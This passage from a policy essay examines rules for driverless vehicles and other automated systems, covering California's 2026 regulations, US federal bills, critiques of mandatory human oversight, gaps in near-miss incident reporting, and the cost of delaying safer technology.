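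This would help someone like the pedestrian Cruise's car dragged, because the company held the best recordings. But the directive provides compensation to people for harms such as injury and damaged property, so a hospital that has to rehire its nurses, or an airline that loses money in an outage, would still depend on its contract.

### California's rules

California's new rules for driverless vehicles, adopted on 28 April 2026, resemble a staged withdrawal of the human driver. For an ordinary car, a company must drive 50,000 miles with a test driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each stage. Before its ordinary cars can operate in a wider range of conditions, a company must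 update its safety case and test for another 25,000 miles, under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

Tests over these distances screen out only frequent problems. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure shows with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once every 17,000 miles, approximately. A 25,000-mile test has a 0.25% chance of encountering a condition that occurs once per 10 million miles.

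The rules for emergencies are stricter. Since 1 July 2026, companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and the person answering must know the vehicle's situation. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to order its fleet to leave. The 30-second limit addresses the long waits dispatchers faced during the San Francisco blackout. An order to leave would have helped less, because many of the cars were stuck waiting for remote staff.

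California sets no minimum number of remote assistants, but a company must explain how it decides how many to have available. It may assign a request only to someone trained and certified for that kind of request. Assistants need a valid driving licence, which can be a foreign one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A bill described in the California Senate Committee on Transportation's analysis, *SB 1246* (2026), would add rules for remote staff and for technicians who deal with incidents locally.

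The DMV can also reverse part of a staff cut by requiring a test driver or support worker in the car. Previously, its only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary halving of Cruise's fleet. It can now restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or road types, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November. Police can issue notices when a driverless car breaks traffic law, but the rules specify no penalty.

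### Federal proposals

Congress has considered several bills on driverless vehicles, but none of the bills below appears to have become law by early December 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act would require developers to have a safety case and would limit state and local regulation. It advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Debbie Dingell, one of its two original sponsors, voted against that draft. Critics objected that companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to the regulator. Without that requirement, a regulator may read a safety case only after an accident.

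The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill, covers driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles. The House transport committee approved an amended version on 22 May, according to ITS America's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026). It would require remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Developers would also have to explain how a truck warns nearby road users when it enters a minimal risk condition, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*. That seems useful when a truck stops on a fast road.

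Senator Markey's office promised a bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location, qualifications and network delay, and strengthen reporting requirements. The reporting requirements could make the most difference. Location and delay don't explain the wrong answer in Austin, and rules about them would not have shortened the queue in San Francisco.

The Trump administration is developing rules for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

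The table applies the rules and proposals to earlier cases, as if each had been in force at the right time and place.

| Case | Rule | What it would have required | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle's 911 software | AI Act | Call-takers with the training and authority to overrule it | How long patients may wait |
| Tessa | Product Liability Directive | Compensation for medically recognised harm from a defect | Whether the helpline stayed open |
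| Cruise dragging | California | A safety case that covers making an injury worse | Whether the car must wait before moving |
| San Francisco blackout | California | An answer to first responders within 30 seconds | The number of remote assistants |
| Austin school bus | California | An agent with certification for that kind of request | A second opinion before passing the bus |
| Austin school bus | BUILD America 250, if it covered robotaxis | An agent in the United States, as this one was | The accuracy of the answer |

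None of these rules directly requires an organisation to show that it can manage with fewer people before it cuts staff. California comes closest, because it requires testing with a driver first, but it requires no equivalent test for the size of the remote team.

### Green's case against mandatory oversight

Rules like Article 14 assume that people can oversee AI systems if they have the right tools and training. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often cannot tell the two apart.

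Green also argues that such policies can do harm. An agency may get a faulty algorithm accepted by promising that a human will make the final decision, even if it could not otherwise defend using the algorithm. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both the justification and the evidence before going ahead.

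Gaube and colleagues agree with these critics that oversight is sometimes impossible and that bad arrangements create an illusion of control. But they judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, and they divide the work into layers. One person may check individual outputs as they appear, developers may look for patterns over weeks, and compliance staff may enforce rules and contracts. A radiologist who reads one scan at a time and cannot spot a gradual decline in a system's accuracy could rely on a colleague who compares thousands of scans.

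Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, specialists at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, have a similar worry about relying on a person as the last safeguard. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), they propose assessing AI as one part of a plant's existing safety barriers, which should be as independent of each other as practicable. They also point out that AI systems learn from plenty of data about normal operation but very little about emergencies. An operator may therefore have to take over just when the AI's advice is least reliable.

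These replies improve the design of oversight, but they don't fully answer Green's objection. Both papers propose frameworks without testing whether organisations that adopt them have fewer accidents. Layers also work slowly, so a monthly review would not have helped the pedestrian in San Francisco. The most convincing answer to Green would be a test whose result can stop a deployment. If reviewers with ten seconds per case catch only 5% of planted errors, the organisation should give them more time or not use the system. If it only sends them on another training course, Green is right that their presence mainly provides cover.

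### Failures that nobody has to report

Many of the warnings in earlier cases came from incidents in which nobody was hurt, which the law often does not require organisations to report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on actual harm. Providers of high-risk systems must report a death within 10 days, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, and other serious incidents within 15 days. A near miss does not count. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes would probably not have counted under such a definition, since the company reported no collisions or injuries.

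Near misses matter because they are common enough to reveal a change in risk. Suppose a service normally has one injury and 100 near misses a year, and its risk doubles. Two injuries in a year would not be convincing evidence of the change, because a service whose risk had not changed would have two or more in 26% of years. But 200 near misses would be practically impossible if the risk had not changed.

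California's new reports include some events without injuries, but they could miss many stops that block traffic. A company must report an "immobilization" when a car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. Most of the cars that stopped in the San Francisco blackout blocked traffic but eventually drove on by themselves, so their stops would not clearly meet this definition. According to Senator Markey's office, the AV Safety Data Act would expand federal reporting.

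California has also dropped its "disengagement" reports, which covered test drivers taking over for safety. Those figures were hard to compare because cautious drivers take over more often. The replacement reports cover takeovers after a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction. They may omit cases where a driver takes over because a fully working car has made a bad decision, which are the hazards developers are meant to look for under ISO 21448.

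Staff cuts can make incident reporting worse. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. An organisation that removes its operators may therefore record fewer failures only because fewer people are there to notice them. Rewarding workers for being accident-free can also discourage them from reporting accidents, as Banks told the National Academies workshop.

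Even complete reports are hard to combine without shared definitions. If an outage stops 100 cars, one database may count one incident and another 100. A useful report would give both numbers, along with the cause, the operating conditions, the number of staff on duty and how long recovery took.

### The cost of delay

All these tests take time, and if the automated system is safer than people, waiting also causes harm. About 40,000 Americans die in vehicle crashes every year. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled what would happen if the United States allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades.

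Waymo's record allows a rough estimate of the harm caused by delaying a driverless service. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week has 82% fewer per mile. If people would otherwise drive those miles, each week of delay causes about 13 extra injury crashes, and a three-month delay causes about 170. A precaution that delays the whole service is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that. This is the Hand formula, with both the burden of the precaution and the harm it prevents measured in injuries.

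This is a strong argument against stopping a whole industry after one company's failure, as China's permit freeze did, but a much weaker one against removing people one condition at a time. If freeways make up a tenth of the driving and the figures are otherwise the same, keeping the cars off them would lead to about 1.3 more injury crashes a week, not 13. A company can take other precautions while its cars continue to carry passengers, such as rehearsing a blackout, hiring more remote assistants and staffing its emergency line.

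The argument also depends on knowing that the system is safer. Waymo's estimate comes from more than 270 million miles, while a developer that has just met California's minimum has 100,000. At four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 0.4 injury crashes in 100,000 miles, so a car several times as dangerous could still drive that far without one.
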